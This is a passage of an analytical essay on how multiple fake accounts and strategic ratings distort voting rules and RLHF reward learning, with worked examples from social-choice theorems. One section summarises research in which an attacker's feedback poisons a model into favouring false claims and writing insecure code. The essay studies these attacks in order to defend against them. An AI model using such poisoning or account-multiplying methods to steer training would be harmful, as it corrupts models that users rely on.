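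But suppose Ana ranks C first, A second and B last, while Ben ranks B first. B wins because it is higher on the list than C. Ana can then open another account that ranks A first, which makes A win, and she prefers A to B.

### Neutral lotteries

If the developer wants to treat all answers alike, Conitzer provides a complete list of what is possible. The theorem covers anonymous rules that may use chance, and it requires neutrality, participation and full Sybil-proofness. Every such rule works as follows:

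1. With some fixed probability k, choose one of the answers uniformly at random and ignore the votes.
2. Otherwise, draw two of the answers uniformly at random.
3. If there is at least one vote and every vote prefers the same answer of the two, choose that answer.
4. If not, toss a fair coin between the two.

The developer can choose only k. The most responsive rule has k = 0, so the examples below use that value.

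With three answers there are three pairs, each equally likely to be drawn. Suppose every rater ranks A over B over C. The developer adopts A if the draw produces A and B or A and C, which happens two thirds of the time. The other third of the time, the draw produces B and C, and the developer adopts B even though everyone prefers A. This violates Pareto efficiency, and no neutral rule of this kind can do better.

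A unanimous favourite wins less often as the list of answers grows. With m answers, it is in a fraction 2/m of the pairs, so it wins with that probability, which is 20 percent for ten answers and 4 percent for fifty.

A dissenting ballot does more or less damage depending on where it disagrees. Each ranking in the following table comes from at least one account, and the number of accounts behind it does not matter.

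| Rankings that occur | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C only | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| A, B, C and B, A, C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A, B, C and A, C, B | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| A, B, C and C, B, A | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

A single voter with the reverse ranking disputes every pair, so each answer wins a third of the time and everybody else's feedback has no effect. If a voter only swaps A and B, everyone still agrees that C is worst. The lottery is therefore somewhat better than a blind draw when people disagree about how to rank the good answers but all recognise a terrible one. With a large public pool, though, somebody will probably rank the terrible answer first, by mistake or as a joke.

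The lottery does stop the trick of submitting different ballots from several accounts. Suppose Ana reports A, B, C, and Ben and Chloe report B, A, C, so that A and B each win half the time. Ana then opens another account and reports A, C, B, so the accounts now disagree about B and C. A still wins half the time, but B's chance falls to one third and C's rises to one sixth, so Ana has only moved probability from her second choice to her last.

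A rule simpler than drawing pairs would choose the unanimous favourite if there is one and otherwise pick an answer at random. But that rule fails participation, meaning that a voter can do better by staying away. Suppose the answers A, B and C are worth 10, 9 and 0 to Ana, and everyone else ranks B first. If she stays away, B wins for certain and she gets 9. If she votes honestly, there is no unanimous favourite, so the answer is picked at random and she gets 6⅓ on average. Drawing pairs avoids this problem because an honest vote can only change the result of a comparison in the direction she wants.

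### Why not draw one rater at random?

The lottery that adopts the favourite of one randomly drawn account is also neutral, and it is Pareto efficient because the winner is always somebody's favourite. Answers with more support are more likely to win, so an answer that 70 percent of accounts rank first wins 70 percent of the time. But that also means the lottery is not Sybil-proof, because each extra account gives Ana another chance of being drawn.

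The failure is hard to repair because of a theorem in Gibbard's *Manipulation of Schemes That Mix Voting with Chance* (1977). He proved that every strategyproof lottery is a mixture of schemes in which only one individual can affect the outcome and schemes that restrict the outcome to a fixed pair of alternatives. Drawing a rater at random is a mixture of the one-person schemes, and Conitzer's rule is a mixture of the schemes on pairs. The theorem would also allow a majority vote on a randomly drawn pair, but that is not Sybil-proof when accounts are free.

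If the lottery must also be Pareto efficient, and there are at least three alternatives, only random dictatorships remain. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) describes these as choosing each voter with a fixed probability and adopting that voter's favourite. Anonymity requires that probability to be the same for all accounts. But by the lemma, a second copy of Ana's ballot must not change anything, and in an equal draw between Ana and one opponent it raises her chance from one half to two thirds. So no lottery over three or more alternatives, neutral or not, can be fully Sybil-proof, satisfy participation and be Pareto efficient.

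Another rule draws at random from the distinct favourites, so every answer that anyone ranks first is equally likely to win, however many accounts support it. This rule is neutral, satisfies participation, is Pareto efficient and is proof against duplicate votes, but it is still not fully Sybil-proof, because a rater can gain by opening a second account that votes differently. Suppose Ana again values A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and Ben, the only other rater, wants C. With one account each, A and C are equally likely and Ana gets 5 on average. If she opens a second account that ranks B first, all three answers are equally likely and her average rises to 6⅓, because C is now less likely to win and she values B almost as much as A.

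### Choosing a set of behaviours

So far, raters could hold any ranking. Some questions have more structure, which gives the developer more options. Suppose a developer asks which of three behaviours a chatbot should adopt: adding links to sources, making jokes and using emoji. The outcome can be any set of these behaviours, including all three or none.

A rater's preferences over such sets are separable if adding a behaviour the rater considers good always improves the set and adding one they consider bad always makes it worse, whatever else the developer adopts. For separable preferences, Bonifacio and Fioravanti cite a theorem that Fioravanti proved with Jordi Massó. It states that the rules that are strategyproof, proof against duplicate votes and able to produce every possible set are exactly the quota rules in which each behaviour needs either at least one vote or a unanimous vote.

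Suppose Ana wants links and jokes, Ben wants only links, and Chloe wants links and emoji. If one vote is enough to adopt a behaviour, the chatbot uses links, jokes and emoji. If the vote must be unanimous, it uses only links. The developer can also use different rules for different behaviours, for example by including a safety warning if anybody wants it but allowing swearing only if everybody wants it.

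These rules also resist extra accounts with different ballots. If one vote is enough to adopt an item, Ana's first ballot secures everything she wants, and a second could only add items she dislikes. If adoption must be unanimous, her first ballot blocks everything she dislikes, and a second could only block items she wants. The rules are deterministic and treat all items alike if every item has the same quota, but they don't treat adoption and rejection alike. Each item is a separate two-answer vote with a default, so a single troll can impose any item when one vote is enough, or block any item when unanimity is required.

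Bonifacio and Fioravanti also describe a rule that looks much closer to majority voting. It counts each distinct set of wishes once and adopts any item that appears in more than half of the sets. With separable preferences, this rule satisfies participation and is proof against duplicate votes. In the example, links appear in all three sets, and jokes and emoji in one each, so the developer adopts only links. But Ana can open two more accounts, one asking for jokes alone and the other for all three behaviours. Links then appear in four of the five distinct sets, jokes in three and emoji in two, so the developer adopts links and jokes, as Ana wanted.

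Separability excludes some plausible preferences. Ana might like a summary at the top of an answer, tolerate one at the end and detest having both. Suppose each summary needs only one vote and Ben votes for the one at the end. Ana gets the version she tolerates if she abstains, but gets both summaries if she votes for the one at the top, so the quota rule no longer satisfies participation. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that the problem extends beyond this example. They consider the rules that, on separable preferences, have five properties: they satisfy participation, are proof against duplicate votes, allow every set to win, depend only on raters' favourite sets and treat items alike. If even one non-separable preference is allowed, at least one of these rules loses a property. If all preferences over sets are allowed, no rule has all five.

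### Choosing a point on a scale

Other questions ask for a point on a scale, such as how formal or how long a chatbot's answers should be, from 0 to 10. A rater's preference is single-peaked if the rater has one ideal point and likes outcomes less the further they are from it in either direction.

The usual choice here is the median report, which is strategyproof but not Sybil-proof. *False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money* (Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo, 2011) shows this with three raters whose ideal points are 1, 2 and 3. The median is 2. If the first rater opens two more accounts, the reports become 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, and the median moves to 1.

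Their remedy is to add copies of a default. If n accounts send reports x₁ to x_n, and the default is α, the outcome is

f(x₁, …, x_n) = median(x₁, …, x_n, α, …, α), with n − 1 copies of α.

Suppose the default is 5. If the reports are 6, 8 and 9, the rule adds two copies of 5, and the median of 5, 5, 6, 8 and 9 is 6. If the reports are 3, 8 and 9, the median of 3, 5, 5, 8 and 9 is 5. In general, the outcome is the default if it lies between the lowest and highest reports, and otherwise it is the report closest to the default.

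Each new account adds another copy of the default, which cancels the account's weight. If the rater at 9 in the first example opens a second account and reports 9 again, the full list becomes 5, 5, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 9, and the median is still 6. The second account could change the outcome only by reporting a number below 6, which would move the median further from 9.

Todo and colleagues prove that no other deterministic rule is anonymous, Pareto efficient and fully Sybil-proof on such a scale. Their proof starts from Hervé Moulin's earlier theorem that every anonymous, Pareto-efficient and strategyproof rule on a line takes the median of the n reports and n − 1 fixed points. Under the theorem, these points can differ from each other and change with the number of accounts, and Sybils exploit any such change.

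For example, suppose the fixed point is 5 when there are two accounts, but both fixed points are 10 when there are three. If two raters report 6 and 8, the outcome is the median of 5, 6 and 8, which is 6. If the rater who reported 8 opens a second account and reports 8 again, the outcome becomes the median of 6, 8, 8, 10 and 10, which is 8. To prevent this for all possible reports, every fixed point must have the same value, regardless of the number of accounts. A rule of this form also satisfies participation. *False-Name-Proof Facility Location* calls it the target rule. Todo and colleagues extend the idea to options arranged in a branching tree, where the outcome is the Pareto-efficient point closest to the default.

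Conitzer and Yokoo wrote in 2010 that there appeared to be little hope of a positive result from restricting preferences, since problems arose even with two alternatives. The target rule is Pareto efficient on a scale with any number of points, so they were too pessimistic about efficiency. They were right about majorities, though. On a two-point scale, the target rule is a veto in which the default stands unless everyone reports the other point, so a majority alone cannot change it.

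The rule can give a poor outcome even when most raters agree. Suppose 999 people want 0 and one person wants 10. With a default of 5, the outcome is 5, and the distances between people's ideal points and the outcome add up to 5,000. The median, 0, would give a total of 10. Choosing a different default doesn't solve the problem, because the developer has to set it before knowing where the majority will be.

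Todo and colleagues show that in the worst case this loss grows in proportion to the number of raters under any deterministic Sybil-proof rule. If two raters are at opposite ends of the scale, at least one of them is some distance from the outcome, wherever it falls. If many honest raters then join at that person's ideal point, they look just like that person's Sybils, so the rule must not let them pull the outcome closer. Each of them ends up at least that far from it.

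Adding randomness improves the worst case only a little. One Sybil-proof lottery chooses the lowest and highest reports with probability one quarter each, and the midpoint between them with probability one half. With n raters, its total distance can be n/2 times the smallest possible total, compared with n − 1 times if the developer always takes the lowest report. Todo and colleagues prove that no Sybil-proof lottery can guarantee a ratio below (n − 1)/2.

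If the developer instead wants to minimize the distance between the outcome and the person furthest from it, requiring a strategyproof rule to be Sybil-proof as well does not worsen the best possible guarantee. The best deterministic strategyproof rule guarantees that this distance is at most twice the minimum possible, and a Sybil-proof rule can match that. For lotteries, the best ratio is 3/2, whether or not the rule must be Sybil-proof. The target rule ignores how many people are at each point, and the largest distance does not depend on that number either.

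All this depends on preferences being single-peaked. A user might want answers of either one line or several pages and hate anything in between. Suppose this user's favourite length is 2 and second choice is 8. The default is 5, and everyone else reports 8 or 9. If the user doesn't report, the outcome is 8. If the user honestly reports 2, the outcome is 5, which the user hates.

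## How a reward model weighs several accounts held by one person

Reward-model training is a vote in which every comparison counts, whereas the Sybil-proof rules for free accounts ignore how many accounts support each answer.

Suppose 100 people with one account each compare answers x and y to the same question, and 60 prefer x. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards is ln(60/40), or about 0.41 in favour of x. If a supporter of y opens 21 more accounts and votes for y from each, the count becomes 60 to 61. The gap is then ln(60/61), or about −0.02, so y has the higher reward. With only two answers, the one with more votes gets the higher reward, so extra accounts can reverse the ranking as easily as they can reverse a majority vote.

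Extra accounts can also pay off before they reverse the sign, because the size of the gap affects how often the trained model gives each answer. With the standard penalty for drifting from the model's earlier behaviour, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

(earlier probability) × exp(r/β),

where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the earlier model gave x and y equally often. If β is 1, the trained model gives x 60 percent of the time, as if the developer had drawn one account at random. If β is 0.1, it gives x 98 percent of the time. Ten extra accounts for y reduce that to 86 percent, and 21 reduce it to 46 percent.

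The reward model is fitted to which answer each account prefers, not to how much its owner cares. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a hypothetical chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The few students who need the grant lose far more than the others gain. Extra accounts would let those students express how strongly they feel, but anyone else with time to spare could use extra accounts in the same way.

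### Several answers and the Borda count

With three or more answers, the reward model may not follow the majority even if nobody cheats. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard training ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule in which each ballot gives an answer one point for every answer it ranks above. Their theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a reward model that can assign any score to any answer, and a small penalty on large rewards so that a best fit exists.

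An equation from Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, shows why the theorem holds. Call an answer's win rate the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the answers in the pool. At the best fit, every answer x satisfies

observed win rate of x = λ r(x) + predicted win rate of x,

where λ is the strength of the penalty on large rewards. The predicted win rate is what the Bradley–Terry formula gives for the fitted rewards. Both terms on the right increase with r(x), in the same way for every answer, so the answer with the higher observed win rate must have the higher reward. Borda points also measure how often an answer beats the others, so they produce the same order.

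Suppose three raters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. B gets 7 points, A gets 6 and C gets 2. B wins, although three of the five raters prefer A to both B and C. Without the penalty, the best-fitting reward for B is about 0.31 higher than for A, so the model predicts that 42 percent of raters prefer A to B, but 60 percent do. B leads because all five raters prefer it to C, while only three prefer A to C.

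Ana is one of the three raters who rank A first. The table shows what she can do with extra accounts, and what happens if two of the three lie while using only one account each.

| Reports | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three A, B, C and two B, C, A | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Ana adds one account with A, B, C | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Ana adds two accounts with A, B, C | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Ana adds one account with A, C, B | 8 | 7 | 3 |
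| No extra accounts, but two A supporters report A, C, B | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Two copies of Ana's honest ballot make A win 10–9. One extra account is enough if she uses it to rank B last, so a developer who looks only for identical ballots would miss the attack that needs fewer accounts. The last row shows that Borda also rewards lying without extra accounts, a problem that strategyproof reward learning tries to solve.

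In this example, Ana's Sybils give the majority what it wanted, but they don't remedy Borda's faults, because supporters of B can open accounts too. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, use the same five rankings, with colours as the alternatives, to argue for a different training target. They point out that removing C, which nobody ranks first, changes the winner from B to A. Their alternative, the maximal lottery, always selects an answer that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, if there is one, so it would choose A here. But it counts majorities of accounts, so Sybils can still change the result. If a supporter of B adds two accounts, B beats A 4–3 and C 7–0, and the maximal lottery chooses B.

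Training data may also differ from these examples, in which every rater judges every pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses a dataset with four judgements of each pair of answers, and randomly keeps one to simulate typical RLHF data. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Xiao and colleagues showed that RLHF respects pairwise majorities when only one person labels each pair. An answer that wins all its comparisons then has the highest possible win rate, so Borda and majority rule agree on it. But each of these majorities is a single label, so if the developer assigns pairs to accounts at random, someone with a tenth of the accounts will decide about a tenth of the pairs alone.

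### Failures that need no Sybils

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward learning against two properties. Pareto efficiency, applied to the whole ranking, requires that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences between pairs form a single ranking, and the model can produce that ranking, the rewards follow it. The five-rater example violates the second property, since the majority ranking is A, B, C and the reward ranking is B, A, C.

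Pareto efficiency holds as long as the model can give any reward to any answer, because an answer that everyone prefers to another also gets more Borda points. Practical reward models are more constrained because they must score new answers by generalising from old ones. Ge and colleagues study a simple model in which an answer's reward is a weighted sum of its numerical features, much as in the last layer of a neural reward model. They prove that fitting this model can violate both properties under a broad class of loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry loss. This can happen even when every rater supplies a complete ranking that some weighted sum would reproduce.

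Their construction has six answers, but Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, note that four are enough. Suppose answers A, B, C and D have the features (2, 1), (1, 1), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01), so D is almost a copy of C. One camp of raters gives the two features weights of 1 and 2, and ranks the answers A, B, D, C. The other camp gives them weights of −1 and 0, and ranks the answers D, C, B, A. The camps disagree about every pair except C and D, where both prefer D.

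If the first camp has 40 people and the second has 60, the best-fitting model also puts D above C. If people in the first camp then open 50 extra accounts and report the same ranking from each, their camp holds 90 of the 150 accounts. The fitted weights become about 0.18 and 0.14, so D's reward is 0.01 × (0.14 − 0.18), slightly below C's reward of zero, although all 150 accounts prefer D. This happens because the same two weights have to fit all six pairs, and the five disputed pairs mostly determine the weights because they have much larger feature differences.

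Here, adding the Sybil accounts makes the fitted model's rewards go against a preference that is still unanimous. The difference in reward is tiny, and I chose the features to produce it.

 Ge and colleagues likewise stress that their results are theoretical.

More flexible models don't necessarily avoid the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto efficiency can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a small neural network of fixed width with bounded parameters. They show that it holds for weighted sums under the idealised conditions that the compared answers differ equally in all directions and by equal amounts, though majority consistency can still fail.

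Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the proof by Ge and colleagues, but the value can be corrected and the theorem still holds. They also tried a fitting method that penalises violations of unanimous and majority preferences. On real preference data labelled by identified annotators, this method produced about 16 percent fewer violations than the standard fit of a weighted sum, so violations also occur outside constructed examples.

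Ge and colleagues propose a rule that satisfies both properties. It fills the ranking from the top, considering for each position only the answers that some weighted sum could place there without contradicting a unanimous preference. From these, it picks the answer that beats the most others by majority. This fixes the fairness failures, but the rule still counts each account as a separate voter.

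### Cloned answers and cloned raters

Near-identical answers can also distort the rankings that standard reward learning produces. In the five-rater example, B leads A by 7 points to 6. Suppose the developer adds three answers that differ from A by a word or two, and raters split evenly whenever they compare two versions of A. Each new version adds an average of 2.5 points to A's score but only 2 to B's, because B loses to it 3–2. With all three in the pool, A leads by 13.5 to 13, even though no rater has changed their mind or opened a new account.

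Procaccia and colleagues call a training method robust to approximate clones if adding a near-copy of an existing answer barely changes the rewards. They prove that the standard method isn't robust and propose a weighted version that is. An answer's weight is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the pool. Near-copies therefore divide roughly one answer's weight between them. If the four versions of A share the weight of a single answer, B leads again.

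Procaccia and colleagues tried standard training and the weighted method on descriptions of Paris written by a language model. The same model played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under standard training, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward, but after the researchers added near-copies, those about art did. The weighted method gave similar rewards with and without the copies. The experiment used one prompt and simulated raters, and the researchers say it does not show how common the problem is in practice.

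Cloned answers are extra candidates, while cloned raters are extra voters, and protecting against one does not protect against the other. The weights in the method above depend only on the answers, so if Ana rates the same answers from ten accounts, her opinion counts ten times. A perfect check that each person has only one account would still do nothing about three near-copies of A. A chatbot user can exploit both weaknesses by repeatedly asking the same question to get many similar answers, then rating them from several accounts.

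### Weighting by label or by account

So far, each account has supplied the same number of comparisons. In practice, some supply far more than others, so the developer must decide whether to weight each label (one recorded comparison) equally or each account equally. To weight accounts equally, the developer divides each label's weight by the number of labels from that account, so that every account has a total weight of 1.

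Suppose Ana likes short answers and labels 300 pairs, each with a short and a long answer. Nine other people like long answers and label 20 such pairs each, 180 in total. The table compares keeping Ana's 300 labels in one account with spreading them evenly over ten. A positive gap means short answers get the higher reward.

| Weighting | Ana's accounts | Weight for short | Weight for long | Fitted gap |
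|---|---|---|---|---|
| By label | 1 | 300 | 180 | 0.51 |
| By label | 10 | 300 | 180 | 0.51 |
| By account | 1 | 1 | 9 | −2.20 |
| By account | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0.11 |

If every label has equal weight, Ana gains nothing by splitting her labels across accounts, but she outvotes nine other people by labeling more. Giving every account equal weight prevents this, but then she can outvote them by splitting her labels across ten accounts.

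A compromise, such as giving an account with n labels a total weight of √n, doesn't remove the conflict. Under that rule, 100 labels have a weight of 10 in one account, but a combined weight of 20 if Ana spreads them evenly over four. Splitting also increases the total weight under any other formula that gives each label less weight as an account submits more, because each label counts for more in a smaller account. A developer who limits the influence of busy accounts in this way therefore gives people a reason to open more accounts.

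A cap on labels has the same effect. If each account may submit at most 50 labels, Ana needs six accounts to submit all 300. Weighting by label makes extra accounts useless only if those accounts don't let her submit more labels than she could from one account.

The choice matters most when workloads are uneven. *Hotter and Colder* (2025) collected sentiment and emotion labels for Icelandic blog comments from 170 annotators, who supplied an average of 114 labels each but a median of only 27.5. These labels did not train a chatbot, but paid and voluntary rating can easily produce the same pattern.

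Weighting by label also lets raters gain influence through the comparisons they choose to label. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) warns that contributors who understand the pooling rule can exploit this. In the five-rater example, each person labels three pairs. If Ana submits her preference for A over B two more times from her existing account, A overtakes B, just as it did when she added two accounts. Under weighting by account, each of her five labels would count three fifths as much as each of her original three did, and B would stay ahead.

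Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, found that developers' technical reports often only partially justify how raters are selected and judgements combined, or don't justify it at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes multiplying each annotator's contribution to the loss by a score for how consistently that person answers. Annotators who label more still count for more if the contribution is summed over their labels, but not if it is averaged. Consistency is also easy to fake from several accounts, since one person with a firm opinion can give the same answer in all of them.

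Coyne's distinction between two roles for raters helps with the choice. Raters may provide evidence, such as whether an answer is true, or they may have authority to decide how a system should behave because they represent the public. Weighting by label makes some sense for evidence, since a careful person who checks 300 answers contributes more than one who checks 20. But if raters have authority, one person's extra work shouldn't give them extra votes, which favours equal weight per person. A developer can only give equal weight to accounts, however, and under that rule a person gains influence by splitting their work across several accounts. Coyne also argues that raters acquire such authority only as a random or representative sample, which a pool that anyone can enter several times is not.

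### Influence through ordinary feedback

The best direct evidence of what one person can do with ordinary ratings comes from Hillel and colleagues. Their simulated attacker could write prompts and rate the model's answers, but could not write the answers or edit the training data. In the main experiments, the researchers trained an open 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 examples, 10 percent from the attacker and the rest from a public feedback dataset.

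In multiple-choice tests, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal 5 percent of the time before training and 51 or 65 percent of the time afterward, depending on the version of the attack. Its score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a routine check of the model's abilities would probably have missed the attack.

Adding honest feedback gave little protection. In a test with false financial news, the model chose the false claim 34 percent of the time without any feedback from the attacker, and 73 percent of the time with 100 of the attacker's examples among 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues found that the attack's success depended mainly on the number of attack examples, and much less on their share of the data. They suggest that the attacker's examples all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback mostly concerns other things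 and doesn't counteract them.

This fits the voting analysis. The attacker supplied about 1 percent of all ratings but perhaps nearly all of those on the targeted question, where there was no majority to outvote. So a developer who knows that only 1 percent of accounts are Sybils still knows little about how much they influence any particular answer.

The effects were much less consistent when the model wrote its own answers. It produced insecure code in 60 percent of the relevant tests, but it went back to its original answers about the invented animal and the false news, even when 40 percent of the data came from the attacker. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them from the attacker, 16 percent of its written answers contained the false content. A different training method, direct preference optimisation, gave much smaller figures of 11 percent in multiple-choice tests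 and 5 percent in written answers.

The researchers used small open models and could not test the safeguards of commercial systems, so the percentages are weak evidence of how vulnerable a large chatbot is. They also did not vary the number of accounts. Under weighting by label, 100 ratings have the same effect whether they come from one account or from a hundred. If the developer accepted at most five ratings per account, an attack using 100 ratings would require 20 accounts.

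## Reward learning that gives raters no reason to lie or multiply

Standard reward-model training lets raters gain influence by misreporting their preferences or opening more accounts. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) present a training method that approximately removes the incentive to misreport, under a strong assumption about what the developer can build. The method still rewards extra accounts.

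### How one rater can ruin the policy

In their model, rewards are again weighted sums of numerical features, but each of the k raters has their own weights. With d features, the reward that rater i gets from behaviour a is

r_i(a) = θ_i1 φ_1(a) + … + θ_id φ_d(a)

Here φ_1(a) is the value of the first feature, such as how many jokes the behaviour contains, and θ_i1 is the weight that rater i gives it. Each rater compares n pairs of answers that the developer chose in advance. An honest rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with these rewards, while a strategic rater answers as if their weights were different. The developer wants the policy with the highest average reward across raters. A method is strategyproof if no rater can raise their own expected reward by answering according to false weights, whatever data the others supply.

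Raters with larger weights choose more consistently. If two answers differ only by one unit of a feature, a rater with a weight of 9 on that feature almost always picks the answer with more of it, while a rater with a weight of 1 often picks the other. Raters can therefore exaggerate how much they care about a feature by always picking the answer with more of it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show the possible damage with an example, to which we add numbers. Nine raters care only about accuracy and give it a weight of 1. Ana cares only about jokes and gives them a weight of 1. Nobody cares about bullet points. The overall size of any rater's weights can be at most 9, and the developer has to choose between two behaviours.

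| | Accuracy | Jokes | Bullet points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.99 |

If everyone is honest, A has a total reward of 8.1 and B has 0.1, so the developer chooses A. But Ana can pretend to care only about bullet points, with a weight of 9. This raises B's apparent total to 8.91, so the developer chooses B. Ana's reward rises from 0 to 0.1, while the true total falls from 8.1 to 0.1. She would need 82 accounts to get the same result by answering honestly.

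The example works because the nine honest raters have much weaker preferences than the model allows. The paper also overstates the loss per rater by a factor of k, because it defines welfare as an average but calculates a total. Even so, the group loses almost all of its reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that raters can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the lowest reward any rater receives, by exaggerating how badly off they are.

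### Why honesty can cost a factor of k

With k raters, any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average reward. For 100 raters, that is 1 percent, and more data doesn't help. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this by turning an election into a reward-learning problem.

Any election with k voters can be turned into a reward learning problem with k raters and one behaviour for each candidate. Each behaviour has its own feature, so suitable weights can produce any ranking. Each rater gets a reward of 1 from their favourite, slightly less than 1 from their second choice and almost nothing from the rest. If the learning method is strategyproof, then electing the candidate whose behaviour it selects is a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, this rule either always follows one voter or never elects more than two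 different candidates.

Suppose the method always follows one rater, who ranks A first and B second, while everyone else ranks B first and A last. The method selects A, for a total reward of 1, although B would have given almost k. Now suppose the method only ever selects from two behaviours, and all raters rank two others first and second. The total reward is then close to zero.

Randomness doesn't remove the problem. Suppose 100 raters have 100 different favourites but share a second choice that each likes almost as much. The best policy adopts this second choice, for a total utility of nearly 100. By Gibbard's theorem on lotteries, a strategyproof method mixes schemes that adopt one rater's favourite with schemes restricted to two behaviours. The two-behaviour schemes could adopt the shared second choice, but if enough behaviours could be that second choice, at least one of them is almost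 never selected. When that one is the shared second choice, the total utility is about 1.

At least when rewards are never negative, the developer can avoid a larger loss by drawing one rater at random and adopting that rater's favourite. Each of the k raters then has a 1/k chance of getting their best outcome, so the average reward is at least 1/k of the maximum. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this lottery as its main example of a strategyproof method for raters with weighted-sum rewards.

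### The pessimistic median

To avoid the k-fold loss, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the developer can set the average level of each feature anywhere within a range, independently of the other features. The possible combinations then form a box, or hyperrectangle. A chatbot meets this assumption if the developer can separately adjust how much it jokes and how much it links to sources. The behaviours in the proof above don't meet it, because adopting one means giving up the others.

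Their method is called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's recorded choices most probable. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights separately.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate.
3. For every combination of weights within these margins, take the median weight of each feature.
4. Choose the policy with the highest reward under whichever of these medians is least favourable to it.

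With unlimited data, the margins disappear. The policy turns a feature up as far as possible if its median weight is positive and down as far as possible if the median is negative, which amounts to a majority vote on each feature. Ana, who likes jokes, gains nothing by exaggerating, because only the sign of the median matters. If she pretends to dislike jokes, she can only cause the developer to reduce them.

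With limited data, an error in somebody's estimated weights can change the sign of the median, so the guarantee is only approximate. With probability 1 − δ, a rater's gain from lying is at most a constant times

κ_i √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where κ_i is large if rater i's comparisons reveal little about some feature. If κ_i stays the same, collecting four times as many comparisons per rater roughly halves this limit.

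Kleine Buening and colleagues also bound how far the policy's average reward can fall below the best possible. With k raters who each give n comparisons, the bound is the sum of a term proportional to 1/√k, which shrinks as raters join, and one proportional to k/√n, which grows. To keep the second term from growing, a developer with ten times as many raters needs a hundred times as many comparisons from each, far more than most raters supply. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, fitted personal reward models to comparisons of text summaries, but used only the five busiest workers, with 5,373 comparisons each.

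The shrinking term also depends on a lemma that the median weight approaches the average as raters join, for any distribution with thin tails. This is true of symmetric distributions but not of all others. Suppose 60 percent of raters slightly prefer long answers, with a weight of 0.1, and 40 percent strongly prefer short ones, with a weight of −1. However many raters there are, the median is 0.1 and the average is −0.34. The method then makes answers as long as possible, although short answers would give a higher average reward.

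The median limits the effect of extreme weights, but not the effect of extra accounts. Suppose 99 honest raters each have a weight for jokes. The median is the 50th weight, counting from the lowest. If someone adds 20 accounts with the highest possible weight, the median of the 119 weights is the 60th. If 54 of the honest raters dislike jokes and 45 like them, the 50th weight is negative and the 60th is positive, so the developer goes from minimising jokes to maximising them. Any positive weights from the 20 accounts would have the same effect.

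### Do the voting theorems apply?

Some other training method might resist extra accounts better than the median. The theorems about free accounts severely limit what is possible, however, if four premises hold:

1. Accounts are free and look alike.
2. Raters may hold any ranking of the behaviours.
3. Raters care which policy results.
4. The guarantee must hold whatever the other accounts report.

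We can then treat the whole training pipeline as a voting rule, as in the proof of the k-fold loss, but with pools of every size. Anyone who could gain from Sybils in the election could also gain from them in the pipeline. So with three or more behaviours, the pipeline cannot be Sybil-proof, satisfy participation and be Pareto efficient all at once, and if it is neutral, the only options left are Conitzer's unresponsive lotteries. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this translation only to study lying, so extending it to extra accounts is an inference. That inference is safest for pipelines that use only rankings. Bradley–Terry data also reflect how strongly raters feel, but raters can exaggerate that, as Ana did with bullet points.

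The premise that accounts are free and identical fits thumbs-up ratings well, but it fits contracted annotators less well because they have to submit documents. Developers may also have some evidence about which accounts to trust. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users answers from two models, one known to be better, and giving more weight to users who prefer the better model's answers. This should help filter out careless users. But a strategic user can rate honestly when one answer is clearly better and lie only on the questions they care about, using as many accounts as they like.

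The theorems assume that raters can rank behaviours in any order, but this needs to hold for only three behaviours, and two features can produce them. Suppose a developer has to choose between leaving a chatbot unchanged, adding source links and adding jokes. A rater's rewards for these are zero, the weight on links and the weight on jokes, which can come in any of the six possible orders. If the developer can also add both, the options cover every combination of the two features, and voting on each feature separately is strategyproof. So whether the assumption holds depends largely on whether the developer can adjust features independently. This seems plausible for jokes and links, but not for detail and brevity.

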